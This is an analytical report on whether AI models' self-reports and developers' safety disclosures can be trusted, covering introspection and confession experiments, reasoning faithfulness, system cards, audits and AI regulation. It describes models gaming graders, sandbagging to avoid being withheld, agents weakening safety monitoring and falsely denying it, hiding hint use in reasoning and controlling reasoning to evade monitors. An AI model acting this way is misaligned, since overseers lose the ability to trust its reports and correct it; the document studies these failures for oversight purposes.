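*Opus 4.7 Part 3* is harsher about an earlier model. It concludes, partly because the model echoed some of Anthropic's own phrases, that the model had apparently "learned to give approved answers on self-reports". Consistency across interviews can't settle whether it had, since rehearsed answers are consistent too. thezvi adds that what a model says about its welfare depends a great deal on who is asking and where. Anthropic may mistake what the model says in an obvious welfare assessment for its real view, and enthusiasts who talk to it for hours may make the same mistake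 about what it tells them.

In the card for Mythos Preview, Anthropic also used emotion probes, which measure internal activity that represents particular emotions. This is better than using interviews alone, because a probe does not depend on what the model has learned to say.

### Reports that somebody can mark

In 2023, Ethan Perez and Robert Long suggested a way around the training problem. They accepted that self-reports were unreliable, but proposed training models on questions about themselves with verifiable answers. This might also make the models more accurate on questions whose answers nobody could check.

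Some models contain many small sub-networks, called experts, and send each piece of text through only a few of them. Geiping trained models to say which expert a particular layer had ranked highest for a particular word, a question with a definite answer. With 256 experts, a random guess is right one time in 256, and an outsider can't work out the answer from the text. The models learned to answer such questions without losing other abilities. This makes accurate self-reports possible in principle, but a question about experts is very different from a question about moods.

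Models may also have information about their own behaviour that others can't easily get. In 2024 Felix Binder and colleagues trained a model to predict what it would do in hypothetical situations, and trained a second model on records of the first one's behaviour. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), the first model predicted itself more accurately than the second model did. If the first model had no information beyond what those records showed, the second should have done about as well. Binder and colleagues found this advantage only on simple tasks and could not produce it on more complex ones.

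OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes an experiment that applies the idea of checkable reports to misconduct by a version of GPT-5 Thinking. After answering, the model is asked for a confession that lists every instruction it should have followed, whether it did so, and any doubts. A grader rewards the confession only for honesty, and nothing in it affects the reward for the main answer. A model that cheats can therefore keep the reward from cheating and earn more by admitting it.

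In one example, the model had to write a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. It got the lengths wrong but put "(12)" or "(18)" after each sentence, which could fool a grader that was bad at counting. It reported the failure in its confession.

A model could try to fool the confession grader as well, but in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026) explain why they expect honesty to earn more reward. If a model has a 10% chance of solving a programming task and a 50% chance of faking it, faking earns more. If a false confession would also fool its grader half the time, an honest one still earns more as long as the grader accepts it more than half the time. It probably will, because the model can point to the trick it used. In the letter-writing experiment, the same weak grader marked both the letters and the confessions. It got worse at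 spotting bad letters as training went on, but the confessions became more accurate, and by the end the model admitted nearly all its failures.

OpenAI gives an error rate of 4.4%, averaged over tests designed to provoke misbehaviour. It defines this as the chance that the model breaks its instructions and then does not confess, so what the figure means depends on how often the model misbehaved. If it misbehaved in half of the trials, it failed to confess

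4.4% / 50% ≈ 9%

of its misbehaviour. If it misbehaved in only a tenth of them, it failed to confess 44%. OpenAI states that the model was very likely to confess when it did misbehave, which suggests that the first figure is nearer the truth. Most of the missed confessions came from genuine confusion about the instructions, and not from an attempt to deceive.

The confessions' weakness is that they leave things out. Barak and colleagues found that a newer version of the training appeared to do worse on a test of sandbagging, which means deliberately doing badly. The model was told that OpenAI would not release a model that scored above 50%. In most of the apparent failures, it admitted giving wrong answers but did not explicitly say that it did so to avoid being withheld from release. Anyone deciding whether to trust the model would want to know the motive even more than the act. Barak and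 colleagues also note that a model might confess honestly when asked about something, yet not disclose what people never thought to ask about.

OpenAI called its work on confessions a proof of concept, and did it on a small scale with a model that is now old. Eleven months later, OpenAI was still reporting that GPT-6 Astra covertly underperformed, which is the kind of conduct that confessions are supposed to reveal.

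### Planting a thought and asking about it

Researchers can check a model's report on its internal state only if they know what that state is. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) therefore created the state, using a method called concept injection. Lindsey recorded a model's internal activity while it read, for example, text in capital letters, then subtracted its activity on ordinary text to get a pattern that represents capitals. Lindsey then added that pattern to the model's activity during an unrelated conversation and asked whether it noticed an injected thought. Claude Opus 4.1 replied that it did, and that the thought seemed related to loudness or shouting.

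Lindsey, who works at Anthropic, requires four things before calling such a reply introspective.

- *Accuracy.* The description must be true.
- *Grounding.* It must depend on the state, so that a different state would have led to a different description. A model that calls itself a transformer is accurate, but it may only be repeating its training.
- *Internality.* The state must influence the report inside the model and not through words that the model has already written. A model that has been writing strangely about one subject for several sentences may notice this, but so would anyone else who read them.
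- *Metacognitive representation.* The model must register that it is in the state before it reports it. If researchers stimulate a model to say "love" and ask what it is thinking about, it may begin "I am thinking about" and then simply say the word that comes most easily.

Lindsey did not demonstrate the last of these directly. But asking the model whether it notices an unexpected thought, rather than what it is thinking about, makes it harder for the model to succeed just by saying the word. Opus 4.1 also reported the injection immediately, before the pattern could have affected anything it had written.

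Opus 4 and 4.1, the best models in the study, detected and named the injected concept in only about 20% of trials, and only when the injection was at the right place and strength. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) reports no false alarms in 100 control trials. At these rates, if 100 of 200 trials had an injection, a model would report 20 of the injections, miss the other 80, and report nothing in the 100 controls. Readers could therefore be fairly sure that a reported concept had been injected. But a denial would be almost no evidence against an injection, because it would lower the chance of one only from 50% to 44% (80 in 180).

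Even a correct report may include many invented details. Opus 4.1 described the injected thought as "overly intense", but Lindsey could verify only that the model had noticed a thought and named it correctly. In another experiment, Lindsey put the word "bread" into the model's reply and then asked about it. The model called the word an accident. But when Lindsey also injected the pattern for "bread" into the model's activity before the reply, it described the word as its own choice. The model's answer evidently depended on some internal record of what it had intended, but that record could be false.

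Sceptics have proposed simpler explanations. A disturbance might make a model more likely to answer "yes" to anything, or the model might notice that something is odd without having access to what it is. In *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection* (September 2026), Zou, Sun and colleagues designed a test in which saying "yes" would not help. They gave a model ten labelled words, injected a concept at one of them or at none, and asked which one it was. The text was the same each time, and only the first word of the answer counted.

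| Model | Found the right word (10% by chance) | False alarms with no injection |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 54% | 11% |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 44% | 37% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 66% | 12% |

When Zou and colleagues injected random patterns of the same size instead of concepts, the models did worse than chance, so they were not simply detecting a disturbance. The success rates are somewhat inflated, because the test used the 300 concepts that each model had located best in earlier trials. The false alarm rate also depended on details as trivial as the order of the labels. In trials without an injection, LLaMA gave a false alarm 30% of the time when the labels 0 to 9 were in order and 87% of the time when they were shuffled.

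The study's main contribution is to show how a model produces such a report. Models contain hundreds of attention heads, small components that carry information from one part of the text to another. Zou and colleagues found one or two "router" heads that help choose which word the model names, and a separate group of "gate" heads that influence whether it reports anything. They could suppress a report through the gate heads even while the router heads were supplying the location. A model can therefore contain the answer and still reply that nothing happened. Earlier work by Macar and colleagues found a similar default "no" that the evidence has to overcome, and traced the ability to detect injections to later training that makes some answers more likely than others. The developer's training may therefore determine both what a model reports about itself and whether it reports a change at all.

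### No better placed than an observer

A model can accurately report a fact about itself without having any special access to it. For example, models can sometimes tell, after writing a sentence, whether they were running at a high temperature, which makes their choice of words more random. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) describes work by Siyuan Song and colleagues in which a different model saw the same prompt and sentence and inferred the setting equally well. An outsider could therefore infer the temperature from the prompt and sentence, without the self-report.

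In another 2025 study, Song and colleagues compared models' answers to questions about language with the probabilities the models gave to sentences. If a model had access to its own workings, its answer about which of two sentences is grammatical should match its own probabilities better than it matches another model's, but it didn't. This need not contradict Binder's result, because Binder and colleagues had trained their models to predict themselves, while Song and colleagues questioned models without that training. Models may be able to learn to access their own workings even if they can't normally do so.

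Welfare interviewers often ask models to rate their own states numerically. *Don't Ask* (Martorell and Bianchi, 2026) examined such ratings in eight open models across 100 conversations each. After each of a model's ten replies in a conversation, the researchers asked it to rate from 0 to 9 how happy, interested, focused or impulsive it was. They compared the ratings with probes for the same four states and, unlike earlier researchers, read the probes both before and after the question.

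The ratings for happiness, interest and focus rose over the conversations while the probe readings fell. Even where a rating clearly moved together with the probe reading taken before the question, that reading explained only 2.0% of the variation in the rating. The reading taken after the question explained 13.6%. Asking the question had changed the model's state a lot. A question about the length of the previous reply, which doesn't mention feelings, shifted the probe readings just as much.

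The ratings had some basis in the model's internal activity. When Martorell and Bianchi pushed a model's activity towards one of the states, the rating moved in the expected direction in 25 of 32 cases. But a rating was most strongly linked to the probe for its own state in only 9 of the 32, compared with 8 expected by chance among the four probes. A finer comparison did find a slightly stronger link with the right probe than with the others. The ratings also changed little when the question was about how the user felt.

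The probes are imperfect too, although they passed two checks that did not involve ratings. The largest of these models is probably far smaller than the ones in Anthropic's interviews, but the ratings did not become more accurate as model size increased from 1 billion to 27 billion parameters. A welfare score in a system card might therefore mainly measure how the model responds to a welfare question.

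### Acting on a state without reporting it

In *All Quiet on the Neural Front* (November 2026), Ferrara studied a state that clearly affects what a model does. Other researchers had found a pattern of activity in open models that separates descriptions of pain from descriptions of fear, sadness and other bad experiences. Ferrara added this pattern to three models while they did neutral tasks, then asked each model to say whether anything had changed and to choose between pain, sadness, fear, a push without emotion, and nothing.

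The injection also altered what the models wrote, so they might have worked out the answer from their own words. To check this, Ferrara asked each question twice, once with the injected state and once with only the altered text. Ferrara ran 12,960 such pairs on two smaller models, one of them in two versions, using pain, sadness or fear. A model named the right emotion with the state but not from the text alone in only two pairs. The largest model, Qwen2.5-32B, never named the pain in 2,880 trials. Keeping the state active while the models answered made little difference. At about the strength the original researchers used, the models named pain in at most 1.9% of trials.

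The information was present when the model began its report, since a simple probe could tell pain from sadness at that point with 98% to 100% accuracy. The state also affected the models' choices. When Ferrara offered the largest model a choice between deleting a user's photographs and turning on a desk lamp, the model deleted the photographs in 80% to 83% of trials under the pain pattern and 16% to 29% under the sadness pattern.

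The models may have learned to deny having feelings. Ferrara tested versions with an add-on that removes this trained denial, and the smaller one became more likely to report a push without emotion. But this also happened when nothing had been injected, so the add-on had only replaced one habitual answer with another.

"Pain" may also be the wrong name for the pattern. Under its influence, a model completing the words "I feel" often wrote that it was guilty or ashamed, but never used a word for physical pain. A wrong label could explain why the models didn't choose "pain", but not why they reported no change. In all 17,640 of its reports, the largest model in its ordinary form said that nothing had changed. The experiment is not evidence that any of the models suffered, and injected states may differ from ones that arise naturally. Lindsey also had more success with much more capable models.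 Still, if an outsider had asked these models whether anything was wrong, one that was about to delete the photographs would have given a reassuring answer.

Ferrara's last finding gives some support to Perez and Long. After training on 80 tasks, the two smaller models reported the state correctly in all 40 new tasks. But when Ferrara trained models to report some states and tested them on others, the models mostly answered "nothing" or named a similar state they had learned. Perez and Long's proposal depends on skill at questions people can check carrying over to other questions, and here the skill carried over only a little.

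### Knowing and guessing

A model's reports about its own knowledge are much easier to test. Artificial Analysis, an independent firm that tests AI models, measures how often a model guessed instead of admitting that it didn't know, among the questions it failed to answer correctly. In November 2026 the rate was 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. In late October it had been 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon. Astra and Opus 5.5 ran at maximum effort and Carbon at high effort, so some of the gap between them and Carbon may come from the settings.

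These rates are not the share of answers that are wrong. Imagine that one model knows the answers to 700 of 1,000 questions and guesses on 59% of the rest. It gives 177 wrong answers, so its answers are right

700 / (700 + 177) ≈ 80%

of the time. Another model knows only 500 answers but guesses on 4% of the rest. It gives 20 wrong answers, and its answers are right 96% of the time. The second model knows less, but readers can rely more on what it tells them. A low rate isn't enough by itself, though, since a model that never answered anything would score 0%.

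Models guess partly because training rewards it. OpenAI has acknowledged that some datasets score a confident guess above an honest admission of uncertainty. Suppose that a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses k points, and "I don't know" earns nothing. A model whose chance of being right is p then gains by answering whenever

p > k / (1 + k).

A developer can give a model 1 point for a right answer, 0 for declining to answer, and a penalty of k points for a wrong answer. If k is 0, the model should always guess. If k is 3, it should answer only when it is more than 75% sure. The developer's choice of k therefore affects what the model's confidence means.

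Anthropic reported finding "a surprising number of cases" in which Opus 5 confidently gave an answer about which it was unsure. In those cases the model failed to report its uncertainty, a fault that more training could perhaps correct. Progress is uneven, however. According to Anthropic's card for Mythos 5.1, that model declined to answer less often than Mythos 5 and gave both more right answers and more wrong ones. Outsiders can at least measure for themselves how often a model is right, is wrong or declines to answer, using a few hundred questions from their own field.

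### What agents say they did, and why

On 20 October 2026, OpenAI described two recent cases in which agents had treated routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring. One of the agents then falsely denied having done so. According to ABC News, OpenAI thought the behavior could be "benign" over-persistence but had no satisfying explanation. Someone relying only on the agent's denial would have concluded that the monitoring was intact. If an agent would deny something whether or not it had done it, the denial is uninformative.

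A model doesn't need introspection to describe its past conduct. A customer only needs an agent to read its own log and summarise it honestly. Whether it does so can depend on whose instructions it is following. Anthropic found Mythos 5.1 less likely than earlier models to claim falsely that it had finished a task. But it was less honest under pressure than recent Claude models, and more often followed instructions to say something it knew to be false if it judged the harm to be low. Customers often use a model through another company's product and can't see that company's instructions, so they may not know when the model is under this kind of pressure.

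A model's admission deserves more belief than its denial, but not full belief. OpenAI notes that models can be too agreeable. A model may therefore admit to cheating just because the user is sure it did.

Many models also write out their reasoning before they answer, and this text is a self-report of how they reached their conclusion. Researchers have tested whether these reports are accurate by planting a hint in the question. If the hint changes the answer, an accurate account of the reasoning should mention it. According to *Agentic Large Language Models*, models used such hints but acknowledged them in only a minority of cases, so written reasoning can look complete while leaving out what decided the answer.

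Visible reasoning has still been one of the best sources of evidence about why a model did something. The investigators of the Hugging Face attack relied on it when they concluded that the agents wanted to fool the scorer and not people. When Barak and colleagues gave an automated monitor confessions instead of the reasoning, it did worse in many cases, especially at working out whether a hint had influenced the answer. But the UK AI Security Institute reported in December 2026 that visible reasoning is becoming a less dependable guide, though no other method can yet fully replace it. The leading models can increasingly solve hard problems without writing out their reasoning, and they have become better at controlling what it shows when asked to. Anthropic likewise found Mythos 5.1 among the most capable models it had tested at controlling the contents of its reasoning, and took this as weak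 evidence that the model might be harder to monitor. Readers should take seriously any plan to cheat that appears in visible reasoning, but finding nothing suspicious there is less reassuring than it was a year or two ago.

### When a self-report counts as evidence

An outsider may use a self-report when somebody has shown that the report changes with the fact it describes. Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026) show in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* why good behavior and a plausible self-description are not enough. They trained a model to make choices for invented characters, such as which washing machine Gregor Samsa would buy, using random hidden weights for factors like noise and price. They then asked the model what weights it was using. Since the weights were random and never appeared in the training text, the model could not infer them from common sense or repeat them from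 memory.

At an early stage of training, the model's choices matched the hidden weights well, with a correlation of 0.82 (1 would be a perfect match). But the weights it reported had a correlation of only about 0.25 with the ones its choices revealed. Later, the correlation for choices had risen slightly to 0.92 and the one for reports had jumped to 0.83, although nobody had trained the model to report anything. Someone who watched only the choices would hardly have noticed a difference between the two versions, even though the later one described its own weights much more accurately. Some smaller models learned to choose well, but the weights they reported tended to be the opposite of the ones their choices revealed.

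Atkinson and colleagues also compared the internal components that mattered for making a choice with those that mattered for describing it, in 32 pairs of models. The overlap was much greater in the accurate models, with an average similarity of 0.34 compared with 0.08 in the others. A test like this could one day show whether a report is grounded without anyone checking its content. So far it has worked only in this narrow setting, and it requires access to the model's internals, which outsiders don't have for most leading models.

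Customers can run a simpler test of whether an agent accurately reports what it did. They can give it 50 tasks, secretly make 25 of them impossible by removing a file each one needs, and count how often the agent claims success. If it reports failure on 24 of the impossible tasks and success on nearly all the others, its reports are good evidence for similar work. If it reports success on all 50, its reports are no evidence of whether it succeeded. The same method can test a model's reports of what it knows, by mixing unanswerable questions with ordinary ones.

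Outsiders can't test a leading model's reports about its moods by setting the mood and seeing whether the report changes. Anthropic found that the negative feelings Mythos 5.1 expressed in use came almost entirely after it had failed at a task. Those expressions are more informative than a rating that hardly changes, because they vary with something people can observe. But a model that had only learned how frustrated people write would also express negative feelings after failing.

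A test result also applies only to the version tested. Atkinson and colleagues took a model whose reports were poor and made them good just by continuing the same training, and a developer could just as easily make a model's reports worse without noticing. Customers who trust an agent's reports should repeat the test whenever the developer updates the model.

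## Competing proposals for making disclosures reliable

Outsiders often can't verify what a developer publishes, and they don't know what other evidence it has. A developer may face no consequences for a misleading report, and few readers have the time or skill to use a long report. The proposals differ mainly in which of these problems they would solve.

### Publishing the evidence itself

Many people want outside auditors to verify developers' safety claims. Cotra, who works at METR, thinks this is premature because nobody has a settled method for measuring whether a powerful model would try to escape human control. An auditor who confirmed that a risk was "very low" would only be endorsing somebody's judgement. Cotra wants developers and outside investigators to publish far more of their findings so that other scientists can reach their own conclusions.

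Developers would also learn from each other. Rival companies find it hard, legally and socially, to share details in private, so their researchers read each other's system cards and risk reports. According to Cotra, who often talks to such researchers, these documents rarely contain enough practical detail for them to copy a training or monitoring method. Scientists outside the industry could help set safety standards. They would suffer from a catastrophe like everyone else, but they gain less from moving fast than a developer's employees do. Readers could judge the investigators too. If an investigator publishes only a verdict, nobody can tell whether the work was careless or too friendly to the company.

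The investigators of the Hugging Face attack described their methods in an appendix but did not publish their prompts or code. Cotra, who co-wrote the investigation, believes a careful reader can interpret the findings about as well as the investigators can. That is probably a little optimistic, because the investigators had more than a thousand transcripts and chose which parts to show.

Selection is the main weakness of the proposal, since a developer could publish a great deal of evidence and still leave out the worst. Letting an outsider choose at random would help. If a model misbehaved in 3% of its transcripts, a random sample of 100 would include at least one case

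1 − 0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 95%

of the time, so a clean sample would be good evidence that the rate was below 3%. A hundred clean transcripts chosen by the developer would show very little.

Some evidence is also dangerous to publish. Charnock and colleagues distinguish the training that shapes a model's behaviour from the monitors that catch violations. A developer can usually describe the training without revealing a weakness, but a detailed description of a monitor could help an attacker, or a misaligned model, get past it.

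### Reviewers, and the risk of rewarding silence

Published evidence is useful only if somebody reads it critically. Critical reading may soon matter more, because there are reasons to expect system cards to get worse. As models become more dangerous, a developer that wants to call the risk low will have to stretch the evidence further, while admitting the danger could bring government restrictions. Developers will also guard their methods more closely, so their cards will rely more on evidence that outsiders can't see. And developers increasingly use models to help produce the cards, so quality may dip while the models' writing is just good enough for busy staff to accept.

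This is a forecast, though, and the trend so far is, if anything, in the opposite direction. Reed and colleagues had the impression that reports were becoming more detailed, and models can repeat experiments and read transcripts on a scale people can't. Developers will also have more reason to write good cards if governments and rivals start reading them more closely.

Critical reviews are useful whichever proposal is adopted. A reviewer can check whether each conclusion follows from the evidence, look for other explanations of a good result, and ask the people who built a test how they interpret the score. The virology test on which o3 seemed no better than o1 shows why asking them is worthwhile. When a card relies on private tests, a reviewer can press the developer to show the transcripts and code to an outsider the developer trusts.

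Reviews give readers badly needed help and make weak arguments embarrassing, but they can also discourage developers from publishing. Suppose a flawed card costs a developer $20 million in bad publicity and lost sales, while publishing no card costs it $5 million. A developer that can't write an excellent card will then publish nothing. Critics can easily create this situation by accident, because they have nothing to quote when a card is missing.

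The remedy is to ask every developer the same question. If one developer admits a mistake in training, reviewers can criticise the mistake and then ask its competitors whether they made it too. They should treat a refusal to answer as worse than the admission. The theory of voluntary disclosure depends on this scepticism towards silence, and reviewers can apply it because they know what to ask.

### Standard forms

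Reviewers could work faster if every report answered the same questions. STREAM sets such questions for one kind of test. *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Yang and colleagues, 2025) proposes a more general set, covering who carried out the evaluation, what they tested and how, what access and resources they had, how the developer chose and paid them, and who reviewed the work.

One study scored 20 reports by developers and outside testers, published between 2023 and early 2025, giving each item 0, 1 or 2 points. The average was 0.86 overall, but 0.35 for access and resources and 0.15 for the integrity of the process, which includes selection and payment. Only three reports included any information on this, and it tended to concern people hired to provide human scores for comparison, not the evaluators. None of the 20 reports specified what change to the model would make its results out of date.

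Filling in disclosure forms takes time, and most proposed forms never come into wide use. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) therefore presents a system that collects published results automatically and flags what is missing. It covers 5,816 models and about 102,000 results. Of some 50,000 combinations of model, test and metric, 96.5% lacked at least one basic setting that outsiders would need to repeat the test, such as the limit on the length of the model's answers. In the 180 cases where both the developer and an outside tester had reported a result, the outside testers supplied 16.6% of the basic settings on average, and the developers supplied none.

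For 98.2% of the pairs of model and test, only one party had reported a result. Reuel and colleagues were able to make 181 comparisons between scores from different organisations, and just over half exceeded their 5% threshold for disagreement. GPT-5's score on one mathematics test ranged from 84.7% to 98.9%. The threshold does not account for chance, so some of the smaller differences may mean little, but a gap of 14 points on a test of that kind is unlikely to be due to chance. So even for public benchmarks, few results come with enough information to repeat them exactly.

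Reuel and colleagues' system gives no grades because they worry that developers will present a complete form as evidence of a good evaluation, which they call safetywashing. Staufer and colleagues' scheme carries this risk. A report can get full marks for review by explaining that nobody reviewed it, which would seriously mislead an official who saw only the total.

Forms mainly make reports easier to use. They don't stop a developer from writing something false, as Staufer and colleagues acknowledge. But they do require developers to state some things they could otherwise leave out without lying, such as how much access testers had. If a developer writes "full access", a tester who was refused something can contradict it.

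### Models used only inside the company

System cards contain little information about models that only a developer's employees use. This is a large gap because the more capable model in the Hugging Face attack was a research prototype, and developers now use their best models to write code, produce training data and test other models.

Charnock and colleagues propose a separate report on internal models at least every 90 days, and sooner if their use changes significantly. They would start with four questions: which worrying behaviours the developer watches for and how it would respond to them, how the internal models' abilities differ from those of the public ones, what safeguards apply to the internal models, and what share of the changes to the systems that train its leading models a human expert reviews. The last figure could be especially informative. If it fell from 90% to 20% in three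 months, outsiders would learn a good deal about how much the developer was trusting its models, without learning anything about how to build one.

One proposal would give the public a summary and give regulators and trusted testers the details in confidence. Noam Kolt and colleagues made an earlier, general case for this kind of reporting in *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (2024), arguing that developers hold safety information that governments and other developers need. Confidentiality removes some good reasons for withholding information. A developer can reasonably refuse to publish a method for making a pathogen, but would find it harder to justify keeping the finding from an official bound to secrecy. Confidentiality may also make developers more willing to look for problems. As Charnock and colleagues point out, a company that has to publish whatever it finds about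 its own practices may avoid examining them closely.

Outsiders don't see confidential reports, so they have to trust the officials who do. But they at least know that the evidence exists, because once the law requires a risk assessment every quarter, a developer can't imply that it never made one.

Charnock and colleagues accept that such reports are hard to verify, but they think developers have only weak incentives to mislead, because a written record could later count against them. This seems optimistic, since a record deters lying only if somebody can compare it with the facts. Giving testers access produces better evidence. David Rein of METR spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new vulnerabilities. METR has since assessed the most capable internal models of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, the first assessment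 of this kind to cover several companies. However, a developer that disliked the findings could refuse access next time.

### What the law requires and punishes

California, New York and the European Union have turned parts of these proposals into law. California's SB 53 places most of its duties on companies that develop the largest models and have annual revenue above $500 million. The EU's code of practice is voluntary, but developers can use it to comply with the AI Act, which is mandatory.

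| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | EU AI Act and code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | January 2026 | January 2027 | Duties from August 2025, fines from August 2026 |
| For the public | A safety framework, and a report with each new model | Much the same as in California | A summary of training data |
| In confidence | Quarterly summaries of risks from internal use | Quarterly summaries of risks from internal use | A safety report on each of the most capable models |
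| Deadline for reporting serious incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on severity |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |

SB 53 also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless they were reasonable and made in good faith. It lets California penalise a large developer for breaking its own published framework, which gives the developer a reason to promise little. The law defines reportable incidents narrowly. If nobody is killed or injured and no catastrophe occurs, a developer has to report an incident only if a model deceived the developer to get around its controls. The deception must also have happened outside a test designed to provoke it and have shown a materially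 higher risk of catastrophe. Many of the incidents that developers disclosed in 2026 would probably not qualify.

The EU has stronger powers. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate models itself, restrict their sale and impose fines (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI have signed the code (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). Meta has not, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Companies that don't sign must still show by other means that they comply with the Act.

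The Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in late August. In one set, described in Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, it asked some of the most advanced developers about security, outside evaluations and the monitoring of models after release. The Commission can fine a company for an incorrect, incomplete or misleading answer. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the Office has also opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers. Whistleblowers may be especially useful because a developer's employees know which tests it ran but didn't mention.

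The EU has the legal power to verify claims, demand evidence and punish lies, but its evaluation unit, which has to cover every leading developer in the world, has 36 people (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*).

### What happened to the training-data summaries

Since August 2025, the EU has required developers of new general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training data using an official template. Developers of models already on the market have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission could not penalize developers for not complying during the first year, so the period before August 2026 shows how well the requirement works without penalties.

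The mandate for training data transparency achieved little among the leading developers. *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) reported in March that OpenAI, Google and xAI had published nothing that met the requirement. Developers could meet it, since four of the five summaries the paper assessed passed, several of them from small open-source teams.

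Shortly before enforcement and penalties began, Maynard's *EU AI Act Training Transparency* counted summaries for 11 models from seven developers, including Google, Meta and OpenAI but not Anthropic or xAI. On 7 August, the AI Accountability Lab (AIAL), a research group in Dublin, reported a much higher count of 39 in *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026). It found only one summary from a Chinese developer, MiniMax.

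Later that month the AI Office wrote to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries. By early December, AIAL's running list, *GPAI Training Transparency*, included 80 summaries, some of them from ByteDance, DeepSeek and Tencent. The threat of fines was probably a large part of the reason, since the duty to publish had not changed. But AIAL also listed 46 models without a summary. The share of models with one was 63%, compared with 66% in August, though AIAL was also adding models to its list.

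AIAL grades each summary for transparency and for usefulness to people such as copyright holders.

| Model | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| Apertus (Swiss AI Initiative) | A | A+ |
| Gemini 3 Pro (Google) | C+ | C |
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | C+ | D+ |
| Grok 4.5 (xAI) | C | C |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 and Fable 5.1 (Anthropic) | C | D+ |
| DeepSeek-V4 (DeepSeek) | D+ | D+ |

Developers got the low grades more for vague answers than for refusing to answer. In August, AIAL found that most developers listed Common Crawl, a huge collection of web pages, as a source without saying which edition they had used, so nobody could check whether it included a particular page. No developer listed the websites it had collected itself, although the template calls for them. Microsoft wrote that it "may use" a certain method to filter out illegal content, which would be true whether or not it had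 filtered anything.

The rules are partly responsible for vague summaries. The law calls for a summary that is broad rather than technically detailed, partly to protect trade secrets. According to Mondaq's *European Commission Releases Mandatory Template for Public Disclosure of AI Training Data*, the Commission also doesn't plan to audit the content of the summaries, although it can act on complaints and on warnings from its scientific advisers. A developer therefore risks much less by publishing a vague summary than by publishing none.

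*The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* uses the term "enforcement gap" for the difference between what a law requires and what anyone checks. It finds this gap in the food labels that inspired many AI disclosure rules. In 1994 the US Food and Drug Administration found that 48% of the products it sampled misstated their vitamin A and C content. The agency later stopped random sampling, and between 1998 and 2008 it won only two court injunctions for misleading labels.

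Under AB 2013, California's law on training data, a full disclosure could cost a developer far more than the penalty for withholding it. A developer that admits to using copyrighted books gives their authors evidence for a lawsuit. The likely penalty, under a separate law on unfair competition, is at most $2,500 per violation, and AB 2013 names no agency to enforce it. OpenAI and Google responded with brief, general statements and Anthropic with a more detailed one, while xAI sued to block the law.

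The paper also describes an impact gap, which remains even when a disclosure is accurate. If every good model learned from the same copies of the web, a customer who objects to that has no alternative. This is less of a problem for safety, where Gray Swan found such large differences in cheating between models that a customer with accurate figures could easily choose a better one.

### Lawsuits and cautious wording

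Governments can also act against misleading reports under general laws. In October 2026 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI in an investigation of possible consumer protection violations. CBS News reported that the agency wanted documents on safety incidents and safeguards. Later that month the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives, according to Axios. The Los Angeles Times reported that California sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleging that the Hugging Face attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards.

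The best argument for this approach is that investigators, unlike reviewers of system cards, can compel a company to hand over its internal records and compare them with its public statements. The FTC's power over deceptive practices also covers voluntary statements. California's suit, by contrast, is about the harm rather than how OpenAI described it. A developer that expects to be sued over an incident has a reason to say less about it.

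To see how strong that reason is, suppose that an incident will cost a developer L in damages if it becomes known, that the chance of discovery without an admission is p, and that hiding it brings an extra fine of F. Admitting it costs L. Hiding it costs p × (L + F) on average. Admitting is cheaper only if

F > L × (1 − p) / p.

If L is $50 million and p is 20%, the fine has to exceed $200 million. California's maximum of $1 million per violation is far too small unless the developer commits hundreds of violations. The EU's maximum fine, 3% of turnover, would be enough for a company with turnover of about $7 billion or more, if the Commission imposed it in full. If regulators are so short of staff that p is only 10%, the fine has to exceed $450 million. Large fines can partly substitute for good inspectors, and vice versa, but small fines with few inspectors achieve almost nothing.

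Developers can also protect themselves by warning about everything. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* gives the example of sesame. After American food companies had to declare it as an allergen, more products listed it, because a company is less likely to get into trouble for declaring too much than too little. The same incentive encourages companies to write "may" and "could" in prospectuses and system cards.

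Regulators could reduce the problem by asking for numbers and dates, which leave less room for such wording. They could also reduce penalties for prompt admissions. SB 53's exception for reasonable statements made in good faith protects a developer that made an honest mistake in its report, but not one whose admission becomes evidence in a lawsuit about the incident itself.

### Auditors and who pays them

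The newest American commitments rely on outside auditors. On 29 September 2026, AI companies signed a voluntary accord with President Trump. According to Reuters, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have now agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls aren't due until 31 January 2027, so the auditors could be in place before anyone has settled what they should check.

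Cotra's objection applies here too, but auditors can answer simpler questions, such as whether the developer ran the tests it described on the version it released, whether it left out any results, and whether the monitoring was switched on. The answers would provide most of what the theory of voluntary disclosure requires, because readers would know what evidence existed and that the published part was accurate.

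This need not take long. If 5% of the claims in a card are false and an auditor checks 20 chosen at random, the chance of finding at least one false claim is

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%.

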